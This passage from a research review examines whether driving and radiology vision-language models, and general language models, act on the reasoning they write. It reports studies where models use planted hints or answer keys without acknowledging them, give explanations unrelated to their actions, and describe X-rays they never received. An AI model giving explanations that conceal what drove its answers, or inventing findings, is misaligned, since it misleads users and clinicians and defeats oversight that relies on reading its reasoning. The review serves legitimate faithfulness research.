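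Sharma and colleagues checked whether this happened because the model had learned to use the parts of an image that radiologists look at. They used Grad-CAM, which estimates which parts of an image most affected a model's output, and compared its maps with the radiologists' cursor traces. The average correlation was 0.083 without cursor training and −0.004 with it. With cursor training, the maps matched the traces more closely for consolidation and atelectasis, but less closely for most of the other conditions. Grad-CAM gives only a rough picture of what a model uses, but these results provide no evidence that the model adopted the radiologists' way of searching an image.

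*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* seems to report the opposite, but its results are compatible with the earlier findings. Its model, GazeX, trained on eye-tracking recordings from five radiologists. GazeX's predictions of where they would look had a correlation of about 0.63 with their actual gaze, both horizontally and vertically, compared with 0.44 and 0.37 for a model trained only on boxes drawn around the gazed-at regions. But these predictions are part of GazeX's output, and a model can learn to predict where radiologists look, just as it learns to predict what they see, without either prediction describing its own processing. GazeX diagnosed less accurately when its developers removed any of the three parts of its gaze training, so the recordings did contain useful information.

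In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave search paths, written out as coordinates, to two models that had not trained on their data. On images where Qwen3-VL had missed every abnormality, it found 70% of them when given paths that stayed in a narrow central region and 12% when given random coordinates. On normal images where it had invented findings, the narrow paths corrected 83% of the errors and broad ones 44%. Yet the radiologists who searched narrowly agreed with the original reports least often (68.3%, against 78.2% for broad searchers). This makes it harder to say why the paths help, because if the models had benefited by copying good search habits, the broad paths should have helped more.

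### Looking at the image or guessing

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on the image. They blacked out the region where a disease would be visible and counted how often each model named the disease anyway. The original model did so in 19.6% of cases, the one trained on spoken reasoning in 6%, and the one that also learned cursor positions in 4%.

The researchers left the report-trained model out of this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the apparent benefit came from human reasoning or whether any training on chest X-rays would have had the same effect. A model can also get a low rate for a disease by rarely naming it, and the model with cursor training found only 4% of the pneumonia cases in MIMIC. A black rectangle is also easy to detect, particularly for models that have learned from annotators who were asked to comment on image quality.

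When the researchers asked for an interpretation without supplying an image, every model they tested described abnormalities every time, including the two that had learned from spoken reasoning. Those two had learned how a radiologist talks about an X-ray and could talk that way without seeing one.

Three radiologists rated how well the written steps supported each model's findings. On the MIMIC images, they gave the model trained on spoken reasoning 4.73 out of 5, though it was right on only 40.3% of those images. With cursor training, accuracy rose to 59.0% while the rating slipped to 4.68. The ratings measure plausibility, which had little to do with accuracy here. The report-trained model is missing from these ratings too, because it writes no chain of thought.

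### Training on a planner's own computation

Even a careful transcript of a radiologist is a partial account, but the rule-based planners that Gao and colleagues used in place of human drivers can supply a complete one. Their result is therefore a natural test of whether models learn better from faithful records. The error reduction mentioned earlier, from 0.47 to 0.26, was with three cameras. With eight cameras, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.26, and the share of paths that missed the target by more than a set margin fell from 10.13% to 5.99%.

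However, without a comparison with ordinary annotations, the gain can't be credited to the source of the reasoning. Part of it probably comes from the end of each trace, which states the manoeuvre the planner chose and its immediate effect on the car's motion. A language model that had seen only the finished path could have written this part just as well.

NVIDIA's labels, which people and language models wrote after the event, reduced the error in difficult scenarios by 13%, and Gao and colleagues' planner traces reduced it by 45%. These figures can't replace the missing direct comparison, because the models had different tasks. NVIDIA's model had to predict human drivers on real roads, while Gao and colleagues' model had to predict a deterministic program in simulation. A planner that always brakes when a gap falls below a threshold is easier to learn from an explanation than a person who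 only sometimes brakes.

Another of their experiments shows that training on faithful traces can still produce a bad model. They trained models on one planner at a time, with detailed traces. One planner, IDM-MOBIL, was built for following cars and changing lanes, and it handles turns and junctions badly. Its traces were as faithful as any, but the model trained on it alone had an error of 3.60. The model trained on the best single planner had an error of 0.40, not far below the 0.47 achieved with the mixture of planners and no text. The decisions the model imitated mattered at least as much as whether it received the reasons for them.

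### When the reasoning makes no difference

Song and colleagues ran the reverse experiment. They started with a driving model that had learned to reason before planning, then removed parts of its training data to see which ones it needed. Their dataset, DriveMind, contains about 50,000 driving situations, each with camera images and a text giving the car's current state (such as its speed), recent path and route. The model learns to write a chain of thought and then the path for the next few seconds.

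The table gives scores out of 100 at three seconds. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, a simulator carries out the plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

| What the model trained with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text inputs and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and text inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
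| Text inputs only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, no recent path | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and reasoning, no recent path or current state | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Images and reasoning, no text inputs | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasoning barely changed the model's scores, even when the images were left out too. Removing the car's speed and recent path made the scores much worse. The results were the same with a second base model, LLaVA-1.6.

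From these results Song and colleagues derive what they call the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. It holds that the model plans mainly from the text inputs, which serve as a shortcut, and that its reasoning is a by-product with little influence on the path. They support this by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes while the model writes a new one. In the final layer, while writing the path, the model gave 27% of its attention to the text inputs, 19% to its own reasoning and less than 2% to the images. (A fifth of the attention is not nothing, and attention weights are poor evidence of influence anyway. The unchanged scores are the stronger argument.)

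The hypothesis fits this experiment well, but the experiment is a poor test of whether reasoning can help. Over three seconds, most cars carry on roughly as they were going. If speed and recent path are enough to predict what comes next, then *G*, the improvement that reading the record could bring, is close to zero, and even excellent reasoning could not have raised the score much. A test without speed and recent path would be more informative. Song and colleagues did train a model with images and reasoning but no text inputs, and it scored 79.19, but their main results don't include a model with images alone for comparison. If that model had scored 70, it would have shown that the reasoning helped substantially.

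The finding also concerns a particular kind of text, explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote for a path it had already been given. Reviewers checked about 5,000 of the samples, and only two needed rewriting. Reviewers can therefore approve nearly every explanation in a dataset that makes no measurable difference to how a model drives.

Song and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, which they hoped would tie the path to the reasoning. The closed-loop score fell from 92.38 to 91.74. This isn't surprising, since they rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the right layout, but not whether the path followed from the text.

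### Moving the explanation behind the answer

A gain from training on explanations may come from the model reading its own steps before it answers, or from what the explanations taught it during training. One way to tell is to put the explanation after the answer, so that it can't affect the answer. *SCOTT* (2023) rejects this order because an explanation that can't affect the answer isn't guaranteed to be faithful.

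Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared training on rationales placed before the answer with training on rationales placed after it. They gave a larger model, Mistral-7B, common-sense questions with the correct answers, had it write a rationale for each, and trained three small models on the results. On one set of questions, GPT-2 scored 63.1% after training on answers alone, 67.2% with rationales before the answers and 70.9% with rationales after them. The second order did better for all three models on all three sets of questions. A model trained this way can stop after the answer at test time, so it benefits from the rationales without having to write them.

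They also scrambled the words of each rationale. GPT-2's score dropped only slightly, to 69.6%, when the scrambled rationale came after the answer. It dropped sharply, to 34.6%, when the scrambled rationale came first, because the model then had to generate the jumbled words and base its answer on them. A few key words placed after the answer worked as well as the full rationale.

The comparison is imperfect because the rationale in the example that Wadhwa and colleagues print begins "The answer is B because", so the answer comes first in either case. The models were also very small, and a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder throws faster doesn't require many steps. But driving narrations also put the action before the reason, and a model could learn from them that red lights matter without its stated reasons influencing its braking. NVIDIA's improvement in path prediction could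 have come from this kind of learning.

Explanations that teach a model which cues matter should make it rely less on the wrong ones. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this with explanations written by people in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The standard training data contain accidental cues. Sentences that share many words usually get the label "follows", and sentences with "sleeping" or "nobody" tend to get "contradicts". A model can score well on such cues without understanding either sentence.

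Ross and colleagues trained six models with and without the explanations, again placed after the label, and tested them on cases where the cues give the wrong answer. With little training data, the explanations made most of the models more robust, but with more data they made most of them less robust on several of the tests. Larger models benefited more, though the largest had only 774 million parameters, which is small by present standards. This pattern may not hold for current models, but DriveMind is a newer example, with a model about ten times that size. The model's training texts discussed traffic lights and pedestrians at length, yet it kept relying on speed and recent path.

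### Reasoning from the wrong problem

A more drastic test keeps the reasoning in front of the answer but takes it from a different problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A conventional search algorithm called A\* finds the shortest path by repeatedly exploring the cell *n* with the smallest value of

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

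where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is an estimate of the number still to go. The algorithm can log every cell it considers, together with these numbers. Such a log is a complete record of how the solver found the path, and software can check every line of it.

Researchers trained models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, so that nothing learned beforehand could interfere. A model trained on solutions alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. A model trained with a correct log of the search before each solution solved 79.9%. The researchers then shuffled the logs, so that each maze had its own solution but the log from a different maze. The model trained on these solved 83.3%, although none of the logs it wrote was valid for the maze it was given. On a second type of maze, which had loops and open spaces, the model trained on correct logs solved 56.2% and the one trained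 on swapped logs solved 89.1%.

Even the models trained on correct logs didn't always reason as the logs suggest. Among their correct solutions, 97.7% came with a valid log for the first type of maze and 81.1% for the second. In a smaller experiment with mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, this share fell to 51.8%. Reinforcement learning on the second type raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but lowered the share of correct solutions with valid logs from 81.1% to 43.4%.

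It is unclear why an irrelevant log helps so much. When the researchers swapped only some of the logs, accuracy fell, then recovered as they swapped more. They infer that consistency matters more than meaning, and *Position* (2025), an essay by the same group, repeats the suggestion. This would also fit Wadhwa and colleagues' results, because scrambling destroys the normal form that a swapped log keeps. Alternatively, the extra tokens may give the model room to compute something that the words don't express. Wadhwa and colleagues found some support for this when they put meaningless filler tokens before the answer, which improved GPT-2's results, but never as much as real rationales did. A third possibility is that a model trained on correct logs follows its own mistakes, while a model trained on swapped ones has learned not to rely on what it wrote.

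A rise in accuracy after training on records does not show that the model uses the steps in them. The maze models gained more than 70 points from training on logs unrelated to the problem.

### Solutions written by people and by a model

The remaining experiment bears on Xiang and colleagues' claim that written solutions leave out the search. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked former competitors in mathematics contests to solve 50 problems and write down their thinking in great detail. They also collected solutions to the same problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that had learned to reason at length. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B separately on each set of 50 solutions and tested both resulting models on 256 competition problems.

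The model got 19.3% of its answers right after training on QwQ's solutions and 5.5% after training on human-written ones. Without this training, it also scored about 5.5% when given 20 of QwQ's solutions in the prompt.

Du and colleagues then revised the human solutions three times. In the second version, they divided each solution into phases with headings such as "But wait...". In the third, they added simple special cases. In the fourth, they rearranged the steps into the order in which someone might have discovered them, because they had concluded that people write solutions after solving the problem and so present conclusions before the supporting steps. None of these revisions helped, and the fourth version gave 4.5%.

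This is weaker evidence against training on accounts written afterwards than it first appears, because nobody recorded the volunteers while they were solving the problems. Even the rearranged version is a reconstruction, so the experiment has no true process record to compare with. Du and colleagues suspect that differences in style between the writers made the human set harder to learn from. QwQ also belongs to the same family as the model they trained, so its style was probably already close to that model's own. QwQ's solutions did little for smaller Qwen models, and fifty examples are too few to teach much mathematics, which suggests that the solutions brought out an ability the larger model already had.

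Two of Du and colleagues' other results are harder to dismiss. Deleting phrases such as "but wait" from QwQ's solutions hardly changed the trained model's accuracy (18.7%), and adding such phrases to human solutions hadn't helped. This is a reason to doubt that the "hmm" and "wait" in Luo and colleagues' radiology texts contribute anything. A model trained on 50 of QwQ's solutions that ended in a wrong answer also did as well as before (21.2%).

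The content of a radiology record still matters. In a maze or a mathematics problem, the input contains all the facts, and the model only has to work out what follows. An X-ray has to be interpreted first, and the record describes what it shows. GPT-5.2's invented findings did real harm in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, and the mined reports helped in ChestX-Reasoner's. But nobody has shown that the model also needs the links between the findings and the diagnosis.

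A developer could test this by adapting the maze experiment, keeping every X-ray and its diagnosis but swapping the written findings between patients with the same diagnosis. Each report would still give sensible reasons for its diagnosis, but the findings would come from another patient's X-ray. If a model trained on the swapped reports diagnosed as well as one trained on the originals, then including each patient's own findings would not have improved the diagnoses.

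## Tests of whether driving and radiology models act on their stated reasons

Finding out whether a model acts on the reasons it writes requires an intervention test on a single trained model. Training experiments can't show this because they compare one model with another. They can show, as Song and colleagues found, that a model plans just as well without learning to write reasons.

### Editing the text or editing the scene

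A driving vision-language-action model (VLA) writes a text from its input, then plans a path from both. A tester can keep the input fixed, change the text from "stop for the pedestrian" to "the road is clear", for example, and see whether the path changes. The tester can also erase the pedestrian from the camera images and let the model write a new text and plan a new path. This second test shows whether the text and path respond to the pedestrian, but not whether the path depends on the text, because the model may derive both directly from the images.

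Editing the text requires a control, since even a harmless change of wording alters the numbers inside the network and can shift the path a little. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. For a scene *s*, let *a*_self be the path that the model plans from its own text, *a*_T the path it plans after edit *T*, and *D* the distance between two paths. The raw response to the edit is

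*d*_T(*s*) = *D*(*a*_T(*s*), *a*_self(*s*)),

and its effect is

Δ_T(*s*) = *d*_T(*s*) − *d*_paraphrase(*s*).

If an edit moves the path by 0.7 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 m, the effect is 0.5 m. *D* measures how far the path moved but not in which direction, so a path that shifts right after an edit to "nudge left" counts as much as one that shifts left by the same distance.

### Four driving models with edited text

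The four VLAs that Manalu and colleagues tested connect their text to the planned path in different ways. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its path as one sequence of tokens. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 each write a single sentence, and a separate planning network uses the language model's internal representation of the images and that sentence. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, and its planner receives a compressed summary, called a planning token, instead of the words.

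The researchers used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of annotated city drives, and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of real driving. They edited the text in five ways:

- **Delete:** remove it.
- **Filler:** replace it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
- **Swap:** insert the decision from another scene.
- **Rewrite:** have a language model change the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck on the right to nudging right around a truck on the left.
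- **Negate:** use a template to deny the decision, so that "stop to yield to the pedestrian" becomes a statement that the path is clear.

The table gives the average effect of each edit as the distance in metres between corresponding points of the two paths. For scale, the last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Blank cameras |
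|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION react mainly to whether a normal explanation is present. Deleting it or replacing it with filler had on average 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras, compared with 3.26% for changing its meaning. Their training probably included no empty or meaningless explanations, so the larger effect may only show that unusual input disrupts them. ORION's result is also uncertain because the researchers edited the justification that follows its recommended action, and may have left the recommendation itself in place.

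Alpamayo-R1 responds to the rewritten decisions but hardly at all to the swapped or negated ones. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responds to all three changes of meaning. Its 0.64 m response to rewriting is the largest effect of any change of meaning on any model, and is 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text is weakly coupled to the driving. For Alpamayo-1.5, this conclusion depends heavily on comparing changes to the text with blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras removes everything the model can see, so any single sentence is bound to matter less. The same rewritten decisions moved the end of the model's path by an average of 2.1 m, more than half the width of a typical lane, though much of that may be along the road, from a change of speed.

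Removing Alpamayo-1.5's text altogether changed the planned path no more than rewording the text did. So although a false sentence can push the car off its path, the model would have planned much the same path without the sentence it wrote. In ordinary driving, the images already seem to determine the path.

All three changes of meaning alter the stated decision, and some also alter the reason. They therefore test whether the path follows the decision ("nudge left"), but not whether the decision follows from the reason (the truck).

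### Which way the path moves

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both the size and the direction of the change. They tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. As a check, they first replaced each model's text with an exact copy, and the path did not change.

Inserted text influences ORION's driving, but its meaning has little to do with the effect. Researchers took a text that had led the model to brake and inserted it throughout another drive. It shortened the predicted three-second path in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 m. The same text with its words shuffled had almost the same effect (81.4% of steps, 0.43 m). Replacing the text with repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 m. A text telling ORION to accelerate made it brake.

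Alpamayo-1.5 responded in the expected direction. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened its predicted two-second path by 0.35 m, text about a car shortened it by 0.39 m, and text telling it to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. These small differences add up when the simulated car follows the plan. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a car, it had travelled 20.1 m less than usual.

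The researchers then put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text that said the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped without this text. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane. Text seems to matter most when the visual evidence is weak.

The Alpamayo models were trained on real driving, not CARLA's graphics, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit. This caveat doesn't apply to ORION, which was trained in CARLA.

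### Erasing the object that the text names

For the second kind of test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named as the reason in each model's text, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view. Their editing software also removed shadows and reflections, and five people rated its results 4.61 out of 5 on average for realism and completeness. The final set covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

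None of the new texts cited the erased object, so the models don't merely name objects that tend to appear in such scenes. But the planned path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, yet it planned almost the same path as before. The paper doesn't say how often such mismatches occurred.

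Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, change the scene in words instead. They count an object as an active cause if removing it would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading, and ask models what would happen if, say, a green light were red. For some questions, the model must also plan a path for the altered scene. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across models, accuracy on the questions did not correlate with accuracy on the paths. Some paths changed too much in response to the altered scene, and others did not change. A comparison of so few models could easily miss a moderate correlation, but the results don't support the idea that models that explain causes well also act on them.

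### Agreement and influence

A simpler check is to compare the model's text with its actions without changing anything. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's text gave a definite direction, left or right, and checked which side the model's path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Path ends on the stated side | Gap between median endpoints of "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
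| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

This nearly reverses the earlier ranking. AutoVLA's driving matches its text in 93% of the DriveLM scenes, although most edits to the text's content barely change its path. Alpamayo-1.5 is the most sensitive to content, but its path ends on the stated side less than half the time.

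The two results are compatible because they measure different properties. Suppose a path ends at a sideways position

*y* = *b* + *e* · *t*,

where *t* is +1 if the text says "left" and −1 if it says "right", *e* is the influence of the text, and *b* is the effect of everything else, such as the bend of the road. Switching the direction in the text moves the endpoint by 2*e*. Agreement is how often *y* has the same sign as *t*.

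If *e* is zero but the model takes both *b* and *t* from the same source, the path can match the text every time without depending on it. AutoVLA may be close to this case, since it also receives a driving instruction that could determine both. If *e* is half a metre and the road bends by several metres in either direction, the text influences the path but the match rate is near 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues' results on speed show the same divergence. ORION's path agreed with its stated intention to speed up, slow down or carry on 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation, even though the meaning of its text had no detectable influence on the path. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell to 13% as it approached a car blocking its lane. This is partly because the model slows down early and then keeps writing that it should slow down when it is already crawling, which counts as disagreement but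 isn't a serious contradiction.

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) report in *Commit2Drive* that the speed decision stated by the driving model MindDrive differs from its own planned path on 83.5% of frames. When they forced the model to state a different decision, the path followed the new decision on only 27% to 30% of frames.

Agreement can therefore mislead even when it comes from an experiment. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, cite a study in which disturbing Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs moved the path 5.3 times as far when the text also changed. The text may have steered the path, or larger disturbances may have changed both.

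### Small nudges on a curving road

The low match rate for the Alpamayo models may be due more to the measure than to the models. An endpoint is a reasonable test of a turn at a junction, and the 7 m gap for AutoVLA suggests many of its "left" and "right" statements concerned turns. But the Alpamayo models often write about nudging, which means moving a metre or so within the lane.

Yu and colleagues give an example in which Alpamayo-1.5 writes that it will nudge left because a rubbish bin is sticking into the lane. The car does move left within its lane, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. But because the lane bends right, the path ends 6.58 m to the right of the line along which the car was first pointing, so a test based only on the endpoint would wrongly count this as a move to the right. Such a test can also miss a nudge that is over before the path ends, as when a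 car swings around a bin and returns to the middle of its lane.

Yu and colleagues had people judge 100 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5, after setting aside 50 whose text was wrong about the scene, unsafe or incoherent. The judges, who could see the video and the path from above, found that 74 of the 100 paths carried out the stated manoeuvre. This result isn't directly comparable with the figure of 71 of 155, because many of the 100 texts concerned following a car or keeping to a lane, which are easier to get right. Still, it suggests that the endpoint measure understates how often the model carries out the manoeuvre it states.

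Bends alone may not explain why "left" and "right" paths show no gap. If roads curve equally often in both directions, the curves should cancel out over many scenes, leaving the nudges visible. But with only 155 scenes and bends of several metres, chance could hide a one-metre gap. Recomputing the match rate relative to the lane would settle this.

The paths that the judges still found inconsistent with the text were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than the consistent ones (2 of 74).

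### Edited reasoning in medical models

Answers to medical questions are easier to score than driving paths, because an edited explanation can imply a particular answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) tested two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on 1,000 questions each from VQA-RAD, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans. Their main results cover the roughly 500 questions per model that have short, fixed answers, mostly yes or no. They had the model explain its answer. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in the explanation, such as the size of a mass or the side it was on, and worked out what answer the edited text implied.

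Researchers put edited text in place of the model's own reasoning and had the model continue from there. When the edit should have changed the answer, LLaVA-Med switched to the answer it implied in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma in 61.6%. Paraphrases changed only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, respectively.

These effects are much stronger than in driving, but the tests differ. LLaVA-Med's explanations averaged 11 words, and a typical one says that the heart appears enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, editing this sentence amounts to editing the answer. As in the driving tests, a high score shows only that the model doesn't contradict what it has just written, not that it reasons from findings to a diagnosis. Edits that added or removed a finding had the largest effect (86.0% and 74.3%). Edits that switched left and right had a much smaller effect (17.2% and 47.4%), although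 a question about the side should be just as easy to answer from the text. Bhowal and Mahanta suspect that the models represent left and right poorly. Only 29 and 38 questions were of this kind, but confusing left and right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

The result also depends on where the edited text appears. When the researchers put the same text in the question, labelled as evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it in only 33.3% of cases and MedGemma in 55.9%. They then dropped an instruction to trust the evidence and varied the label. LLaVA-Med followed the text in 34.3% of cases when it was labelled "evidence", 24.2% when it was attributed to "a senior radiologist", and 16.0% when it was labelled "your own earlier finding". MedGemma's rates stayed between 42.5% and 46.9%, with the lowest for "a medical student". A tester who puts edited reasoning in the prompt as a note may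 therefore conclude that a model ignores its reasoning, even though it would have followed the same words where its reasoning normally appears.

A different test plants a cue in the input and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Bhowal and Mahanta describe an experiment of this kind by Moll and colleagues, who gave a chest X-ray model a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did, and accurate answers did not reliably come with good explanations.

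### Swapping, hiding and removing the X-ray

A model can act on its text even when the text has little to do with the patient. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers depend on the image. They asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions and changed only the X-ray. In some tests, they substituted another patient's X-ray, in which the finding was either the same as in the original or reversed. In others, they blacked out the region a radiologist had marked or removed the image.

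LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question it answered, whichever X-ray it was given. In Bhowal and Mahanta's test, the same model's answers followed edits to its reasoning almost three quarters of the time. The question sets differ, but together the results show how an explanation can determine an answer without being based on the image. A doctor who checked only whether the answer followed from the explanation would miss this problem.

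Three of the other multimodal models did use the image, but not very reliably. They changed 48% to 54% of their previously correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite finding, and 22% to 26% when the new X-ray had the same finding. Blacking out the marked region changed 18% to 34% of correct answers, compared with 3% to 10% for a corner of the same size. A text-only model scored 55.3% overall and 91.8% on a subset where the correct answer was always "yes".

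The most instructive result comes from a simple classifier that works only from image features, so every answer it gives depends on the X-ray. Yet blacking out the marked region changed just 6.3% of its correct answers. The classifier may rely on signs elsewhere in the image, or need only the part of the finding that stays visible. A small response to one edit therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores what the tester edited, because it may get the same information elsewhere. This also applies to driving models when their cameras still show the truck after a tester has changed the sentence about it.

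Blacking out a region also produces an image that no hospital would produce. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) instead uses an image editor to repaint the marked region without the finding, which is closer to erasing a truck from a street. It keeps only the questions where this edit flips the model's answer, so that the region does cause the answer. These cases would be a good starting point for testing whether the written reasoning changes too.

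Models can also produce an entire explanation without an image. In *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026), leading models described X-rays they had not been given and reasoned from abnormalities they had invented. One model ranked first on a standard chest X-ray benchmark this way. When Asadi told models that there was no image and asked them to guess, their scores dropped markedly. The result of a test that removes the image therefore depends on whether the model has been led to expect one.

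### Other explanations for weak coupling

These tests can't establish that the weak links between text and action come from training on texts that people or models wrote after the fact, because the models differ in too many other ways.

A driving model may fail to act on its stated reasons because of how the text reaches its planner. ORION's planner never receives the words, so more accurate labels might not have made it follow them. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by NVIDIA researchers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name rationalization as the main risk of descriptive text when a separate planner may have produced the action. On this view, the failure comes from the model's design as much as from its labels.

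The two Alpamayo models are a better comparison because both write the same kind of single-sentence explanation, modelled on NVIDIA's cause-and-decision labels. Swapping or negating the stated decision still affects Alpamayo-1.5 far more than Alpamayo-R1, so something other than label style must matter. Manalu and colleagues point to reinforcement learning, which only Alpamayo-1.5 received. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so this comparison can't isolate the cause either.

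Labels written with hindsight can produce a strong link between a model's stated decision and its path. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on decisions that software had inferred from the driver's next three seconds of driving, and on examples of what other decisions would look like in the same scene. When they forced this model to state a different decision, its path matched that decision on at least 99% of frames. When they left the alternative decisions out of training, the path contradicted the stated decision on 25% of frames, up from 2%. As in the braking example, a model trained only on the original recordings can learn the decision and the path separately from the scene, even if every driver had explained themselves perfectly.

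## What faithfulness tests of general language models add

Researchers have run far more faithfulness tests on general-purpose language models than on models for driving or radiology. Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions, which make testing easy because a tester can add one sentence to the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the added sentence.

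### Hints that models use but do not mention

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the new question and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that the biased prompts cut accuracy by as much as 36%.

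In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence, or inserted a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. On algebra word problems, the answer with the full reasoning differed from the answer with none more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it differed less than 10% of the time, so the written steps there had little effect on the answer.

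*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Six kinds of hint were added to exam questions, including an expert's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

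*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Text hints led a model to switch to that answer in 10,276 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

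These percentages depend heavily on how the text is judged. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. An alternative procedure searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
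| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counts any remark about the professor, even if the model then claims to have reached the answer independently. The choice of judge also affects the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh with one method and first with the other, although Young describes the rankings as stable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young attributes the higher score partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

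Whether readers see a mention of the hint also depends on which text they read. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' working notes referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses meant for the user did. GPT-OSS-120B referred to it in 93% of its notes and in none of its responses. A doctor who receives only a finished report, like a user who reads only the final response, doesn't see the working notes.

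### Opposite questions, same answer

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might behave better without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for rationalization in ordinary questions instead. They asked 15 production models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

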